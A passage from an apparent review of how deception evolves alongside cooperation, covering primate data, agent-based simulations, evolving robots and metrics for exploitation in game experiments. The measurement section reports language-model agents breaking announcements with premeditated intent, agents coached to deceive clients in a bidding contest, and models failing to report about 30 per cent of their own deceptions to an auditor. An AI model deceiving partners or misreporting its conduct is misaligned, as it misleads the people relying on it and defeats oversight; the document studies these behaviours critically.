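If each form of conditional cooperation supports some deceivers, species that cooperate in more ways should deceive more often. McNally and Jackson tested this prediction on 24 species of non-human primates: 3 prosimians (the group that includes lemurs), 7 New World monkeys, 10 Old World monkeys and 4 apes. They gave each species one point for forming coalitions, one for sharing food and one for helping to care for the young of others. They took their records of deception mainly from Byrne and Whiten's 1990 catalogue, which was based on a survey of primate researchers, and added examples from later publications. An act counted as tactical deception if it belonged to the animal's normal repertoire but was likely to mislead another animal to the first animal's advantage, whether or not the first animal intended this.

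More cooperative species did have higher rates of recorded deception. Among free-ranging animals, each additional form of cooperation was associated with a rise of 0.96 in log(deception rate + 1) (standard error 0.34, p = 0.010). With captive animals included, the rise was 0.72 (standard error 0.23, p = 0.005). These estimates control for relatedness between species, the number of papers published on each species, and the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. Earlier work had linked deception to neocortex size, but here neocortex size had no significant effect once cooperation was taken into account.

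The records are almost all anecdotes, which McNally and Jackson acknowledge are open to conscious and unconscious bias. They describe their analysis as initial support for the hypothesis, not an authoritative test. Scoring each kind of cooperation as present or absent is also crude, because a species that shares food daily gets the same score as one that does so occasionally. The correlation also does not show that cooperation selected for deception. A species with a richer social life might develop more cooperation and more deception, or might give observers more chances to notice deception. The model also predicts more deception where cooperation requires a larger sacrifice, which McNally and Jackson left for others to test.

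### Deception about the past

Kopp, Korb and Mills (2018), in *Information-theoretic models of deception*, simulated deceivers who tamper with what their opponents remember. Fifty agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), and each remembered the last three moves that opponents had made against it, but not who had made them. In every generation, two offspring replaced the two lowest scorers. Each agent inherited a strategy, such as tit for tat, always cooperate or always defect, and some also inherited a method of deception. The simulations ran for about 5,000 generations, with 30 runs for each setting.

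Kopp and colleagues compared two methods, both of which change the victim's memory just before it chooses its move. "Degradation" replaces the three remembered moves with random ones. "Corruption" turns every remembered defection into cooperation. Suppose an ALLD player meets a TFT player whose last opponent defected. Without deception, the TFT player defects and the ALLD player gets a payoff of 1. After degradation, the TFT player cooperates half the time, so the ALLD player averages 3. After corruption, the TFT player always cooperates, so the ALLD player gets 5. But if the last opponent cooperated, the TFT player would have cooperated anyway, so corruption gains nothing and degradation lowers the ALLD player's average from 5 to 3.

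The simulations support this comparison. Degradation was hard to sustain at costs above about 0.2 per round, while corruption remained viable up to about 0.9 and supported more exploiters over a much wider range of costs. When deception had no cost, deceiving ALLD players and open ALLD players together displaced almost all other players. This took about 2,600 generations with degradation and about 500 with corruption.

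When deception carried a payoff penalty, deceivers did badly against open defectors, as in McNally and Jackson's model. But a few deceivers were enough to reduce the number of cooperators considerably, and open defectors gained most from this. Agents in this simulation cannot tell opponents apart, so an open defector can benefit from a memory that another agent has falsified. In McNally and Jackson's model, by contrast, a deceiver protects only itself.

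In the simulations of corruption, deceivers came and went in waves. They appeared briefly, and then open defectors predominated for many generations. Cooperators eventually recovered because they earned more on average, and then deceivers reappeared. The average of 30 runs, however, looks like a stable mixture of cooperators and exploiters.

Kopp and colleagues offer the simulations as a model of fake news and report a remarkably good match with the way messages spread on social media. Their evidence is indirect. They fitted equations like those used for epidemics to their own simulation's output, and other researchers had fitted similar equations to social media traffic. Very different processes can produce similar curves, so the fit does not establish that false news spreads by the mechanism in the simulation. The results on cost do not depend on that comparison, but they come from populations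 of only 50 agents and a single set of payoffs.

### Why better detection may not help cooperators

Kopp and colleagues conclude that making deception more costly would limit the damage it does. In *Costly hide and seek pays*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) found that a higher cost can instead leave a population with more deceivers. They adapted McNally and Jackson's model to square grids of between 160,000 and 36 million agents, where each agent plays only against its four nearest neighbours. After playing, an agent may copy a neighbour's strategy, and is much more likely to do so if the neighbour earned more.

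Szolnoki and Perc used the payoffs of a donation game with b = 1 + r and c = r, so mutual cooperation always yields 1. They set r to 0.3 for a moderate dilemma and 0.7 for a strong one. Conditional cooperators recognise an open defector with probability p and then defect against it. They never recognise a deceiver, but deception lowers the deceiver's payoff by γ in every interaction. In McNally and Jackson's notation, q = 1, s = 1 − p and d = γ.

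The three types can replace one another in a cycle across the grid, as in rock-paper-scissors. Cooperators who recognise open defectors spread into their territory. Open defectors spread into deceivers' territory, because neither type receives any cooperation there and hiding leaves the deceivers worse off. Deceivers spread into cooperators' territory.

With r = 0.3 and perfect recognition of open defectors (p = 1), cooperators, deceivers and open defectors coexist when hiding reduces a deceiver's payoff only slightly (low γ). As γ rises, deceivers at first become more common. A higher γ slows their advance into cooperative territory, which leaves open defectors with fewer deceivers to displace, so the open defectors decline and eventually die out. Once they are gone, further increases in γ reduce the number of deceivers, and above about 0.4 only cooperators remain.

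Improving the recognition of open defectors has a similar side effect. At γ = 0.2, raising p beyond a certain point makes open defectors rarer, but deceivers take their place and the share of cooperators hardly changes. At γ = 0.31, a high enough p eliminates open defectors, and deceivers and cooperators then coexist. They cannot coexist this way when individuals meet at random. On a grid, cooperators survive because they form clusters in which they mostly meet each other.

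In the strong dilemma (r = 0.7), cooperators can take over completely at one level of recognition (p) but fail to at a higher one. Without deceivers, open defectors take over if p is below about 0.52, and cooperators take over if it is above. With deceivers and moderately costly deception, cooperators take over only at intermediate values of p, where open defectors last long enough to eliminate the deceivers before losing to the cooperators. At higher values, open defectors are too weak to do this, and deceivers survive. When deception costs 0.6, deceivers return gradually as p rises. When it costs 0.05, they return abruptly, and the shares of the three types swing widely near the transition.

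The Phys.org article *Deceptive behavior may (deceivingly) promote cooperation* (2014) quotes Szolnoki as saying that "the extra cost of detection opens the door for even more defection". But in the model, cooperators recognise open defectors at no cost, and deceivers gain because better detection removes their main competitors. Perc's explanation in the same article, that helping one strategy may end up helping another that preys on it, fits the model better.

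Szolnoki and Perc report similar results on random networks and with other rules for copying. But p measures only how well cooperators recognise open defectors. Szolnoki and Perc did not let cooperators see through deceivers, because hiding, which lowers a deceiver's payoff, would then always be a disadvantage. Their results are therefore not evidence against better detection of deceivers.

### Paying agents to investigate

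In *The evolution of deception*, Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) let agents investigate and punish deceivers. They modelled knowledge sharing as a public goods game in which contributors supply truthful information and deceivers only pretend to. For each setting, they ran 1,000 simulations of 100,000 rounds, each starting with a population of 100 defectors. Agents could play in groups of five, with a contribution of 1 and a multiplier of 3, or stay out as "loners" for a fixed payoff of 0.3.

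Two kinds of agent punish open defectors but not deceivers. Pool-punishers pay a fixed 0.7 in advance, even if there is nobody to punish, while peer-punishers pay 0.7 for each defector. Interrogators pay to question cooperators and deceivers and to punish the deceivers they find. Ordinary cooperators pay a small tax that supports punishers and interrogators.

The cost of deceiving rises with the number of agents to be deceived and with the share of open defectors, who make everybody more suspicious. It falls with the deceiver's communicative skill, which Sarkadi and colleagues set at 0.5. By their formula, in a population without loners or interrogators, deceiving costs about 0.02 if one agent in 100 openly defects, 0.18 if ten do and 0.5 if half do. It always costs less than the contribution of 1 that the deceiver saves. In the second version of McNally and Jackson's model, deceivers become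 easier to recognise as they spread. In Sarkadi and colleagues' model, deceivers count as trustworthy, so their own growth does not make others suspicious.

The table gives the average shares for six sets of strategies, all of which include cooperators, defectors and loners. "Cooperative" covers everyone who contributes, including punishers and interrogators, and "free-riding" covers defectors and deceivers. Loners make up the rest. Under strong imitation, agents always adopt the better of two strategies. Under weaker imitation, they can make errors when the payoffs are very close.

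| Other strategies available | Cooperative / free-riding, weaker imitation | Cooperative / free-riding, strong imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of punisher | 99% / 0% | 99% / 0% |
| Both kinds of punisher, deceivers | 19% / 62% | 20% / 62% |
| Pool-punishers, interrogators, deceivers | 19% / 59% | 19% / 59% |
| Peer-punishers, interrogators, deceivers | 20% / 60% | 20% / 60% |
| Agents who interrogate and pool-punish, deceivers | 14% / 60% | 13% / 60% |
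| Agents who interrogate and peer-punish, deceivers | 28% / 49% | 77% / 16% |

Peer-punishers made up nearly the whole population without deceivers, but their share fell to about 13 per cent once deceiving was an available strategy. This happened because nobody defects openly in a population of peer-punishers, so a deceiver arouses no suspicion, loses nothing by deceiving and keeps the whole contribution. After deceivers have displaced the punishers, open defection is safe again. Open defectors ended up slightly more common than deceivers, at 32 per cent against 29 or 30.

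Separate interrogators helped little. When they replaced peer-punishers, the share of deceivers fell from about 30 to 21 per cent, but the share of open defectors rose from 32 to 38 per cent. Defectors may have increased partly because Sarkadi and colleagues removed one type of punisher whenever they added interrogators. Heavier penalties for deception reduced the number of deceivers in every version, but they raised cooperation only where the same agents punished both kinds of free rider. Where those agents used pool-punishment, cooperation rose only when the penalty was more than 1,000 times the standard one.

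Agents who combined interrogation with peer punishment restored cooperation under strong imitation. They made up 74 per cent of the population on average, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points between runs. Sarkadi and colleagues conclude that regulation of shared knowledge should be decentralised and handled case by case. But the combination worked in only one of the two imitation settings, although the settings made almost no difference in the other five games.

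The payoff formulas suggest why. When 99 of these investigators share the population with one ordinary cooperator, each investigator earns about 0.0002 more than the cooperator, because the tax they receive slightly outweighs the difference in costs. This is enough to eliminate the cooperator under strong imitation, but it hardly matters under weaker imitation, and the cooperator may well be copied. With two ordinary cooperators, the investigators have twice as many agents to question and earn about 0.02 less than the cooperators, who then spread even under weaker imitation. As investigators disappear, deception becomes profitable again. Unconditional cooperators displace TFT players in much the same way when TFT has a complexity cost.

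Investigators can fail to deter skilled deceivers. By the same formulas, a lone deceiver among 99 investigators loses 3.2 × (1 − skill). At a skill of 0.5, the loss is 1.6, more than the contribution the deceiver saves. Above a skill of roughly two thirds, the loss is smaller than that contribution, so deceiving yields a net gain. In their own tests, Sarkadi and colleagues found that deception became evolutionarily stable as skill approached its maximum, with or without investigators.

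Punishment is easier to sustain when the punisher profits from it. In *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, Clark and Kimbrough (2017) modelled 3,000 agents, divided into three castes by strength, who signal their strength before a possible fight. Weak agents can bluff, and strong ones can pose as weak to attract victims. The winner takes part of the loser's resources, and more if the loser's signal was false. In the standard setting, a winner from the strongest caste takes 75 per cent from an honest loser and everything from a dishonest one. Although 85 per cent of the agents began as deceivers, severe punishment eventually eliminated deception. Under somewhat milder punishment, deception persisted at rates that differed between castes. These agents compete over resources and have no cooperation to exploit, so the result concerns deception alone.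 The rule for replacing agents also works against rare strategies, because a newcomer copies the richer of two randomly chosen members of its caste, and those two seldom include anyone using a rare strategy.

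## How game experiments measure exploitation and deception

The builder of a mathematical model specifies which agents are deceivers. When agents learn their behaviour instead, experimenters can observe only what the agents do, say and earn, and must infer from that whether some of them exploit or deceive others.

### Cooperation rates and joint outcomes

The cooperation rate is the share of all moves that are cooperative. It does not show which moves were played against each other, which matters because an agent can exploit only a partner who cooperates. The shares of the four joint outcomes add this information. With the agent's own move first, the outcomes are mutual cooperation (CC), being exploited (CD), exploiting (DC) and mutual defection (DD).

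The share of rounds that end in each outcome does not distinguish exploitation from retaliation. When a mistake sets off retaliation between two tit-for-tat (TFT) players, half of their rounds from then on are CD and half are DC, although neither player's strategy is designed to exploit.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, measures how often an agent cooperates after a round in which both players cooperated, and subtracts how often it cooperates after a round in which it cooperated but its partner defected. The difference is 1 for tit-for-tat, 0 for an agent that always cooperates, and 1 − q for a generous tit-for-tat that forgives a defection with probability q. It is undefined for an agent that always defects, because that agent never reaches either situation. *SODE* also records the round in which an agent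 first defects, but this does not show whether cooperation recovered afterwards.

### Two populations that cooperate 80 per cent of the time

Jung and colleagues argue that very different strategies can produce identical scores. For example, consider two large populations playing a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, where partners meet at random within each population. In the "uniform" population, every agent cooperates with a probability of 80 per cent in each round. In the "divided" population, 80 per cent of agents always cooperate (ALLC) and 20 per cent always defect (ALLD). Both populations have the same average score.

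| Measure | Uniform population | Divided population |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 80% | 80% |
| CC, CD, DC, DD | 64%, 16%, 16%, 4% | 64%, 16%, 16%, 4% |
| Mean payoff | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Average payoff per agent | 2.60 for everyone | 2.40 for ALLC, 3.40 for ALLD |

The mean payoff is 0.64 × 3 + 0.16 × 0 + 0.16 × 4 + 0.04 × 1 = 2.60 in both populations. But in the divided population, an ALLC player gets 3 points in 80 per cent of its rounds and 0 in the rest, which averages 2.40. An ALLD player gets 4 points in 80 per cent of its rounds and 1 in the rest, which averages 3.40. ALLD players always gain at the expense of ALLC players, whereas agents in the uniform population exploit their partners as often as their partners exploit them. This difference is visible only when the experimenter reports results for each agent.

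Measuring payoffs per agent requires many rounds, because luck also creates differences between agents. In the uniform population, an agent's average over five rounds typically deviates from 2.60 by about 0.57 points. Over 100 rounds, the typical deviation is only 0.13, so a gap of one point is easy to distinguish from luck.

### Payoff gaps and group welfare

The payoff gap is the exploiters' average payoff minus that of the agents they exploit. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a gap as its main measure of exploitation when different language models play in the same group.

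The gap between exploiters' and cooperators' average payoffs does not measure how much exploiters gain from cooperators. In the example above, ALLD leads ALLC by one point whatever their shares of the population. If 1 per cent of the population plays ALLD, ALLD averages 3.97 points and ALLC 2.97. If 99 per cent plays ALLD, the averages fall to 1.03 and 0.03, and defectors get nearly all their points from one another. Defectors earn more than the 3 points each player would get under universal cooperation only while more than two thirds of the population cooperates. Comparing each strategy's average with that 3-point payoff is therefore more informative than the gap alone.

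Exploitation can also occur without a lasting payoff gap. Two agents that take turns exploiting each other both average 2 points, one less than they would get by cooperating. The gap between their averages is zero, although one of them exploits the other in every round.

Group welfare is the sum of all players' payoffs. To compare different games, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* rescales the total U to (U − Umin)/(Umax − Umin), where Umin and Umax are the lowest and highest totals possible in the game. In the prisoner's dilemma above, two players together get 6, 4 or 2 points, so normalised welfare always equals the cooperation rate and adds no information.

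In other games the two measures diverge. In the collective risk dilemma, a game in the same work, everyone gets 2 points if at least half of the group contributes to preventing a disaster. Players who do not contribute keep an extra point.

| Contributors in a group of four | Total payoff | Normalised welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.71 |

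Group welfare is highest when only half of the players cooperate. Contributors then get 2 points and the others 3, so payoffs are unequal even at the best outcome. Players can even out the gap by taking turns contributing, but if the same two always contribute, the others benefit at their expense while group welfare stays at its maximum.

### Tests with an exploiter or a new learner

A population of ALLC players scores perfectly on cooperation and welfare as long as nobody tries to exploit it. Measuring how exploitable a strategy is therefore requires a test opponent that tries to take advantage of it.

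*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* defines three measures for this purpose. Let S(X, Y) be the average payoff of strategy X against strategy Y, and let C and D be unconditional cooperation and defection.

- SelfMatch = S(X, X), the payoff when X meets itself.
- Safety = S(X, D) − S(D, D), which is negative if X does worse against a defector than another defector would.
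- IncentC = S(C, X) − S(D, X), which is positive if X's partner does better by always cooperating than by always defecting.

In the ten-round donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, the three basic strategies have these values:

| Strategy X | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| TFT | 10 | −1 | 8 |
| ALLD | 0 | 0 | −10 |

SelfMatch does not distinguish ALLC from TFT, but Safety and IncentC do, and they also predict invasions. A strategy with positive Safety would invade a population of defectors, because it would earn more there than they do. If a strategy always cooperates with itself but has negative IncentC, a rare defector would invade its population.

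A direct invasion test places a few copies of a rare strategy in a settled population and compares their payoffs with the residents'. Experimenters can also let the population evolve and count how often the newcomers take over, but this takes many repetitions. The TFT mutant has a 1.3 per cent chance of taking over 100 ALLD players, compared with 1 per cent for a neutral mutant, and an experimenter would need roughly 4,400 trials for that difference to reach two standard errors. The result also applies only to the strategy tested, so a population that keeps out ALLD may still be open to a disguised defector or to an indirect invasion that starts with neutral drift.

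Experimenters can train a new learner against a fixed policy to test whether it can be exploited, without choosing an exploiter in advance. The learner pursues only its own reward and may find ways to exploit the policy that the experimenters did not foresee. The result counts as exploitation only if the learner earns more than it would from mutual cooperation and the fixed player earns less than it would from mutual cooperation. A high reward for the learner is not enough evidence, since a learner that cooperates with a conditional cooperator also does well.

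A learner that finds nothing to exploit may have failed to learn, so its gain is a lower limit on how far a better learner could exploit the policy. In the coin-collecting game of *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, newcomers learned much more slowly against a trained defector, which picked up the coins before they could. In a second game, a modified Pong, training was too unstable for the test to work.

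### Broken announcements

To measure deception, Shi and colleagues divide each round into three stages. First, each agent privately writes down the action it intends to take and what it will announce. The agents then make non-binding public announcements one after another, and finally choose their actions.

Commitment breaking occurs when the action differs from the announcement. The premeditation rate is the share of these broken announcements that already contradicted the private plan:

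premeditation rate = (broken announcements that differ from the plan) / (all broken announcements)

Agents that break their announcements at similar rates can have very different premeditation rates. Claude Opus 4.6 broke 26.7 per cent of its announcements in one game and GPT-5.2 broke 29.2 per cent in another, but their premeditation rates were 98 per cent and 4.5 per cent. Low premeditation may have an innocent explanation, since an agent that announces early can change its plan after hearing the others' announcements.

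The definition is ambiguous in games with more than two actions. Suppose an agent plans to contribute nothing, announces 5 tokens and then contributes 2. This counts as premeditated under the formula, but Shi and colleagues write that a deviation does not count if the action matches neither the plan nor the announcement.

An agent that breaks a commitment has not necessarily misled anyone or gained by it. One of the games is the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split the bill equally. Each gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. A lone diner who orders the expensive dish gets 6.80 and leaves the others with 1.80. In groups of only GPT-5.2 agents, the agents broke 96.7 per cent of their announcements, but few of them can have believed one another. They rated each other at 1.17 out of 5, where 1 means that a player will definitely lie or defect.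 Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4 per cent of its announcements in the same game, but it announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which benefited everyone else.

Shi and colleagues also measure "compliance", how often an agent's action matches what another agent announced. Compliance comes closer to measuring belief, because it concerns the listener's behaviour. But two agents that both defect for their own reasons also match, so high compliance does not prove that the announcement had any influence.

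### Whether stated plans show intent

Shi and colleagues describe a model's private plan to announce one thing and do another as a self-reported measure of intent, because the model generates the plan as text, which may not reflect the computation behind its choices.

The procedure also makes plans and actions more likely to agree. Each agent sees its own plan before it announces anything and again before it acts, so it may carry out a deceptive plan partly because it was reminded of it. The planning prompt also has the agent state separately what it will do and what it will say, which may suggest that the two can differ. Withholding the plan at the later stages would show how much of the premeditation rate depends on the reminders.

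An honest plan does not rule out deception either, because agents can misdescribe their own conduct. Ying and colleagues asked agents in their bidding contest whether they had deceived anyone. After agents had revised their instructions while being encouraged to deceive, two of the models failed to report about 30 per cent of the deceptions an auditor had identified.

### Language models as judges

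The auditor in that study was GPT-4o. It received the client's requirements, a bidder's private profile and one of the bidder's statements, and listed every point where the statement misrepresented the profile. Ying and colleagues derived three measures from these lists. The table applies them to two imaginary agents that each make five false claims in a five-turn session.

| Measure | Definition | One false claim per turn | All five in the opening turn |
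|---|---|---|---|
| Deception rate | Sessions with at least one false claim / all sessions | 1 | 1 |
| Deception intensity | All false claims / all sessions | 5 | 5 |
| Deception density | Turns with at least one false claim / all turns | 1 | 0.2 |

The deception rate changes little once most sessions contain a false claim, and all three measures count a slight exaggeration the same as a decisive lie. Intensity and density can also move in opposite directions. Agents guided to be honest when revising their instructions made false claims in fewer turns than unguided agents, but made more of them per session. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher intensity as greater rhetorical effort, although they define intensity as a count of false claims.

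The deception rate and the density must be equal if a session has only one turn. But Ying and colleagues report a rate of 0.94 and a density of 0.70 for the Qwen model's single-turn bids, so at least one figure does not follow the published formula.

Two human experts scored 50 randomly chosen sessions to test the auditor. The auditor agreed with them on whether a turn was deceptive at a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the auditor and the experts each marked half of the turns as deceptive, this kappa would mean that they agreed on 93 per cent of turns. The auditor's and the experts' counts of false claims correlated at 0.89, although an auditor that always counted twice as many claims as the experts would correlate perfectly. Ying and colleagues do not report how well the two experts agreed with each other, which would indicate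 how much agreement is possible.

The auditor's task was also fairly easy because the profile contained the truth. In one example, a developer needs at least 21 days and the client's deadline is 14. Promising to finish in 14 days contradicts the profile. Saying that the developer takes deadlines seriously creates much the same impression without a false claim, and the auditor might label it honest. The auditor also sees only one statement at a time, so it cannot detect deception that depends on several statements together. The agreement with human experts is therefore evidence that GPT-4o can check statements against a known profile, but not that it can judge intent or what the client came to believe.

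### What a claim of persistence or re-emergence requires

To show that exploiters persist or return, an experimenter has to follow a population long enough for them to disappear and come back. In one of Nowak's simulations, cooperative spells lasted about 50,000 generations on average. If such a spell is equally likely to end at any time, a run of 2,000 generations has a 96 per cent chance of missing its end. A hundred such runs would include about four collapses, which means many short runs can partly replace a long one. This does not work if the population has to drift for thousands of generations before exploiters can invade.

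The average share of exploiters across runs can fall even when exploiters return in some runs. Suppose exploiters start at 50 per cent of the population in each of ten runs, die out in all of them, and later reach 80 per cent in one. The average has fallen from 50 to 8 per cent, although exploiters now dominate one population. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* averages strategy shares over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. This is a sound estimate of how common each strategy is in the long run, but such an average can hide cycles, as it did with the waves of deceivers in the simulations of Kopp and colleagues.

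The number of exploitative acts can also fall because exploiters have taken over. In a population of ALLC and ALLD players where a share y plays ALLD, the DC share is y(1 − y). It is 25 per cent when half the population defects and 9 per cent when either 10 or 90 per cent does. A decline from 25 to 9 per cent could therefore mean that few defectors remain or that few cooperators are left to exploit.

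Records for each round can show changes that an average hides, but they need to cover enough independent groups to be reliable. In the diner's dilemma, Shi and colleagues found that groups of Claude agents broke all their announcements in the first round, 6 per cent in the second and between 12 and 28 per cent in later rounds. The average was 26.7 per cent. With only 20 groups, the later changes may be due to chance, especially if agents in the same group tend to break their word together. Payoffs stayed at about 2 throughout, so the agents had mostly replaced false announcements with open defection.

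An invasion test can show whether selection favours the return of exploiters. The experimenter removes all exploiters, waits for the population to settle, and then adds a few. If they earn more than the residents and spread in most runs, selection favours them. Switching off exploration and mutation then shows whether exploiters can persist without new ones arising at random.

Experiments in which a language model rewrites agents' instructions also need a control without selection, because rewriting alone can change behaviour in a consistent direction. In their control, Pilgrim and colleagues removed two agents at random in each round and replaced them with mutated copies of randomly chosen agents. Accuracy in arithmetic still rose from 38 to 67 per cent over 25 rounds. With ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.117), but a bias from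 rewriting remains possible. In the market that fined wrong answers, accuracy reached 94 per cent, and part of that rise may have come from rewriting alone. Using the control, Pilgrim and colleagues could attribute three of the four changes in accuracy and token use to selection, but not the rise in token use in that market. They note that an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, on cooperation among successive generations of language-model agents, could not rule out such a bias.

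Pilgrim and colleagues treated each run, not each agent, as one observation. In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for tokens, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder, so counting them as 20 independent results would have greatly overstated the evidence.

Experiments on self-revision need a similar control, in which agents rewrite their instructions after receiving random results. Ying and colleagues compared neutral, honesty-guided and deception-guided revision, but the agents in all three conditions received real results. The comparison shows the effect of the guidance, but not how much the agents changed because of their wins and losses and how much they would have changed after any rewriting.

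## Robots evolved to signal and to conceal

In evolutionary robotics, the experimenter supplies bodies, sensors and a scoring rule. The robots start with random control programs, so any signalling or concealment has to evolve. Roboticists and biologists in Lausanne ran two such experiments with robots that competed for food. The second showed that selection against a behaviour can weaken as the behaviour becomes rare, until selection is too weak to eliminate it. The models above do not include this cause of persistence.

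### One food source and ten robots

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated groups of ten robots in a square arena three metres wide. A food source and a poison source stood near opposite corners. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. It gained a point for every 50 milliseconds on the food disc and lost one for every 50 milliseconds on the poison disc. Each group had ten trials of one minute.

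Every robot could also switch on a ring of blue light, without penalty, that the others could see. But only eight robots could fit around the food, and robots sometimes pushed each other away from it. A robot that drew others to the food therefore risked losing its own place.

A small neural network controlled each robot. Its ten inputs came from the camera and the floor sensors, and its three outputs set the speeds of the two tracks and switched the blue light on or off. The robot's genome encoded the strengths of the 30 connections between inputs and outputs. In each generation, Floreano and colleagues kept 200 of the 1,000 robots in the population, then recombined and mutated their genomes to produce the next 1,000. They ran each version of the experiment 20 times, for 500 generations each.

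The versions differed in whether the members of a group were clones or unrelated, and in whether the 200 survivors were the highest-scoring individuals or all the members of the 20 highest-scoring groups. For each combination, a control with the blue lights disabled showed how well the robots did without signals.

| Group members | Survivors | Where robots tended to light up | Effect of the lights on the average score |
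|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best groups | At the food (12 runs) or the poison (8 runs) | Higher |
| Clones | Best individuals | At the food or the poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best groups | At the food or the poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Away from the food | Lower |

Clones that share food help copies of their own genome. When whole groups compete, a robot reproduces only if its group does well, so it too gains from helping the others. Unrelated robots that compete as individuals gain neither benefit from sharing. In a doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, Mitri (2009) reports that the lights lowered these robots' average score by 4.7 per cent. In the other three combinations of relatedness and competition, the lights raised the average score by 7.1 to 16.7 per cent.

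Mitri also varied relatedness in smaller steps, using groups of eight and selecting individuals. The more closely related the robots were, the more reliably their lights indicated the direction of the food. *Conflict of interest and signal interference* reports a similar result for evolving bacteria, whose chemical signalling partly broke down as relatedness fell.

In all 20 runs, the unrelated robots tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 runs they still tended to approach blue light. Floreano and colleagues called this a deceptive strategy and suggested that lighting up far from the food had evolved to reduce crowding around it. They could not yet confidently explain why robots kept following these lights.

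### How the lights marked the food

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) first forced unrelated robots to emit blue light at random, half of the time, wherever they were. As the robots got better at finding food and staying there, more of them gathered around it, so from the third generation on, blue light was denser near the food than elsewhere. From the tenth, robots tended to approach blue light, which had become a useful cue to the food's location even though no robot had evolved to signal.

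Mitri and colleagues then let the use of the lights evolve too. For the first three generations, robots again lit up about half the time, wherever they were. The lights indicated the direction of the food best in generation 16. But robots that lit up at the food attracted competitors, so those that stayed dark there scored better and left more offspring. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to light up at the food than at the poison. Attraction to blue light fell between generations 36 and 200, because the lights had become a poorer guide to the food.

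Blue light still gave some information about where the food was, and the attraction to it persisted. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up near the food, 27.3 per cent did so occasionally, and 11.2 per cent did so more than half of the time they spent there. About a third of the robots avoided blue light, while another third were more than twice as strongly attracted to it as the average robot.

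Crowding helps explain why the lights still revealed where the food was. Suppose five robots sit on the food disc, which covers about 2 per cent of the floor, and light up 13 per cent of the time. The other five are spread over the rest of the arena and light up half of the time. The feeding robots produce only a fifth of the light, but light is still about ten times as dense at the food as elsewhere, so a robot that approaches blue light can find food.

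Mitri and colleagues measured information on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the light's direction perfectly predicts the food's. Light that always pointed away from the food would also score 1, so the measure alone cannot distinguish helpful lights from misleading ones. The robots' continued attraction to blue light is better evidence that it remained, on balance, a helpful guide.

### Why concealment remained incomplete

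Lighting up at the food harms a robot only if other robots respond. When most robots conceal the food, blue light is less informative, and robots evolve to respond to it less. A robot that still lights up then attracts fewer competitors, so it loses little. Selection against lighting up becomes so weak that mutation can produce new signalling robots about as fast as selection removes them.

A simplified calculation shows what difference this makes. Let μ be the chance that mutation turns the offspring of a concealing robot into a signalling one, and let s be the disadvantage of signalling. While signalling robots are rare, mutation adds about μ to their share x in each generation and selection removes about sx, so the share settles at

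x = μ/s.

If s is always 0.1 and μ is 0.01, signalling robots make up 10 per cent of the population. A mutation rate 100 times lower would reduce them to 0.1 per cent. But if the disadvantage shrinks with their share, so that s = kx, the share settles at

x = √(μ/k).

With k = 1, this also gives 10 per cent at first, but the share falls only to 1 per cent at the lower mutation rate. Far more of the behaviour therefore survives when selection weakens than when its strength stays constant.

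The evidence for this mechanism is suggestive. For each generation, Mitri and colleagues calculated how strongly lighting up near food correlated with a low score, and compared this with the robots' attraction to blue light. The two measures were positively correlated, as the explanation predicts, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs. A more direct test would hold attraction at its early peak and see whether the robots stopped lighting up near food.

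The researchers tested the role of mutation by making both mutation and recombination 100 times rarer from generation 250 onwards. The share of time that robots lit up near the food fell by only a third, from 12 to 8 per cent. The information the lights gave about the food and the robots' attraction to the lights did not fall significantly, because robots with fewer harmful mutations were better at finding food, and the larger crowd around it made up for each robot lighting up less often.

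The standard mutation rate was very high. Each of the 264 bits in a genome had a 1 per cent chance of changing, and 88 of those bits encoded the connections to the light, so about 59 per cent of new robots had at least one change in those 88 bits. After the rate was reduced, less than 1 per cent did. Signalling fell by only a third, which suggests that selection against it was very weak, although 250 generations may also have been too few to remove it.

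Signalling may also have become concentrated in fewer runs, which the average doesn't show. At the lower mutation rate, the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.10 to 0.24, three times the mean. With only 20 runs, this implies that signalling was common in two or three, which accounted for nearly all that remained, while robots in the others had almost stopped lighting up near food. At the higher mutation rate, most populations seem to have kept some signalling robots.

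### Concealment, deception and rare deceivers

Mitri's thesis revised the earlier verdict, concluding that the robots concealed information but did not deceive each other. *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication* (Blythe and Scott-Phillips, 2014) draws the same distinction in a simpler simulation with lights and food. It calls lighting up away from food "dishonesty" and staying dark at food "information suppression". The Lausanne robots did both, but a robot that follows blue light because it usually leads to food has not necessarily been misled.

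The 4.7 per cent loss is harder to explain by concealment alone, because robots that learn nothing from the lights should do about as well as robots without lights. Mitri traced the loss to the 2.3 per cent of robots with the most extreme responses to blue light, which scored 0.01 on average, compared with 0.29 for robots at the most successful level of attraction. But so few robots can lower the overall average by only about 2 per cent, less than half of the loss. Some of the rest may have come from robots that followed lights away from the food.

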